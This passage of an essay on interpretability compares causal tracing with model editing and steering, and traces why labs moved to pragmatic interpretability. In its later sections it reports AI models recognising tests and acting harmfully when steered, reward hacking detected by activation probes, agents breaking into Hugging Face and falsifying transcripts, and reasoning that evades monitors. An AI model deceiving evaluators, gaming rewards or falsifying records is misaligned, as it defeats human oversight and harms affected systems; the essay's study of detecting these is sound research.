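where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If facts are best edited where tracing finds them, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average.

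ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' other experiments largely answer this objection. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, and they used other editing methods, including fine-tuning. Across these cases, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. That left much that tracing could have explained, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in the noisy-subject task, which most resembles tracing itself, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose one.

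Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 6 add 7 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer without altering those layers' weights. Hochman and colleagues' later finding that most facts have more than one working path through the layers is consistent with this, but doesn't fully explain the result. Swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so one would still expect the point where information enters the residual stream to matter.

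Their other explanation is that tracing measures where a run carries information about a fact, which may not be the best place to change it. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that researchers have located the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) raises the same problem. Tracing was still useful at a coarser level because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where edits work better on average.

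Later studies give mixed evidence on whether tracing a fact to a layer shows where to edit it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded. These are only a few examples, but they show why a single traced layer is an uncertain target for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that tracing scores correlated closely with edit success across the layers of LLaDA (0.98) but much less so in Dream (0.33), where edits kept working well beyond the layers with high tracing scores. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a fault in tracing is unlikely to explain the difference.

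Editing individual neurons may work better than editing a whole layer. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit. On one dataset of false facts, this gave the highest edit success among methods that locate a fact before editing it. It also disturbed unrelated facts less than methods based on causal tracing did, but it somewhat reduced fluency.

An edit that changes a model's answers may still leave the old information in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open-weight models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which can't be detected by testing the answers alone.

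### Which interventions need a circuit

Researchers can change a behaviour by removing a component, editing weights, or adding a direction to the residual stream. These methods require different amounts of prior knowledge about the model.

| Intervention | What changes | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a component | Its output becomes zero or an average during a run | Which components matter, which can replace them, and what else they do |
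| Changing weights | $W$ becomes $W + \Delta W$ permanently | A layer and a token position for ROME, only training examples for ordinary fine-tuning |
| Adding a direction | $x$ becomes $x + \alpha v$ during a run | A direction $v$, a layer and a strength $\alpha$ |

Knowing the circuit matters most when a researcher wants to remove a behaviour. Without it, the researcher may remove one of several heads that do the same job and see no effect, or remove an MLP layer that every task needs. Marks and colleagues could destroy a model's subject–verb agreement by removing only a few features because they had used the circuit to identify which ones mattered.

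Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, usually needs no circuit. In the simplest method, the direction is the average activation on prompts with some property minus the average on prompts without it. The best-known application was in a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the results from Anthropic's system card. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but in more than 80% of them its output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers therefore steered it away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. Some of these directions came simply from contrasting prompts that called a scenario fictional with prompts that called it real. The model then mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it took the harmful action in up to 8–9% of cases, though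 the rate was 0–5% in most settings. Random directions had neither effect, so the result wasn't merely damage from steering.

The steered model still did no worse than its predecessor, which had acted harmfully in about 11% of cases. Anthropic thought recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and didn't conclude that the model had been scheming. The experiment is good evidence that steering can expose behaviour a test misses, but weaker evidence about how the model would act outside tests, because steering can have side effects that random directions don't reproduce.

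Knowing how parts of a model connect may still help people choose a direction for steering. In a May 2026 post on preliminary work, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether adding that feature will steer behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of individual neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They chose each neuron by what activated it and what it contributed to the output, without tracing a whole circuit.

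Researchers can also use a direction to monitor a model, by measuring it instead of adding it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) used simple code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Classifiers trained on activations caught some cases that a language model reading the written reasoning missed. Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50–96% of runs on three open models, but its definition was broad and included reasoning about hidden tests. The classifiers detect a pattern that accompanies reward hacking, so they can flag the behaviour but don't explain how the model produces it.

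The safety behaviours that developers train into a model also depend on identifiable parts, so knowing those parts can help defenders as well as attackers who have access to the weights.

### Why the laboratories changed course

The Sonnet result influenced Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to working on practical safety problems. They had found progress on the older goal disappointing, and newer models had begun to show behaviours worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. Most existing methods also worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that use tools over many steps.

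Several obstacles they listed are familiar from circuit research. Self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret, superposition can extend across layers, and sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. The team had spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders. It predicted that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Autoencoders were useful for discovering unexpected things in a model, but they did no better at suppressing test awareness in Sonnet than a direction derived from one pair of prompts. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called the pursuit of near-complete understanding useless for that result.

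The team now recommends trying simple methods first and measuring progress on a proxy task, whose results should indicate progress on the real problem. Failure is easier to notice on a proxy task than with a measure such as reconstruction error, but researchers can do well on the proxy without solving the real problem. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts of lying could pass its test but miss strategic deception.

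Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

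Anthropic's other main reason is to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Written records may not be enough for this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, the evaluator METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed.

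Newer tools often describe activations without tracing a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions pointed to cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, which matters because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that one can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may invent thoughts.

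The post also defends the older programme more broadly, arguing that if interpretability has to beat methods that take less effort on every task, researchers will keep whatever improves the score and drop work that improves understanding. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter added that scientists can rarely predict how a major discovery will be used, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to plan for results within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

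Historical examples can't settle how researchers should divide their time now, but some technical work suggests that it is too early to abandon the older goal of tracing circuits in large models. Cammarata claims that most neurons are intelligible, even in models with trillions of parameters, although Henry notes that the only graph from a model of that size shows a hand-picked slice. If Cammarata is right, one of the main obstacles to this goal would be smaller than DeepMind's team assumed.

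DeepMind's team regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and wants to judge it by what it enables people to do. Understanding a model can still count by that standard. The team recommends, as a good example, an exercise in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a language model and others, who don't know the goal, try to find it.
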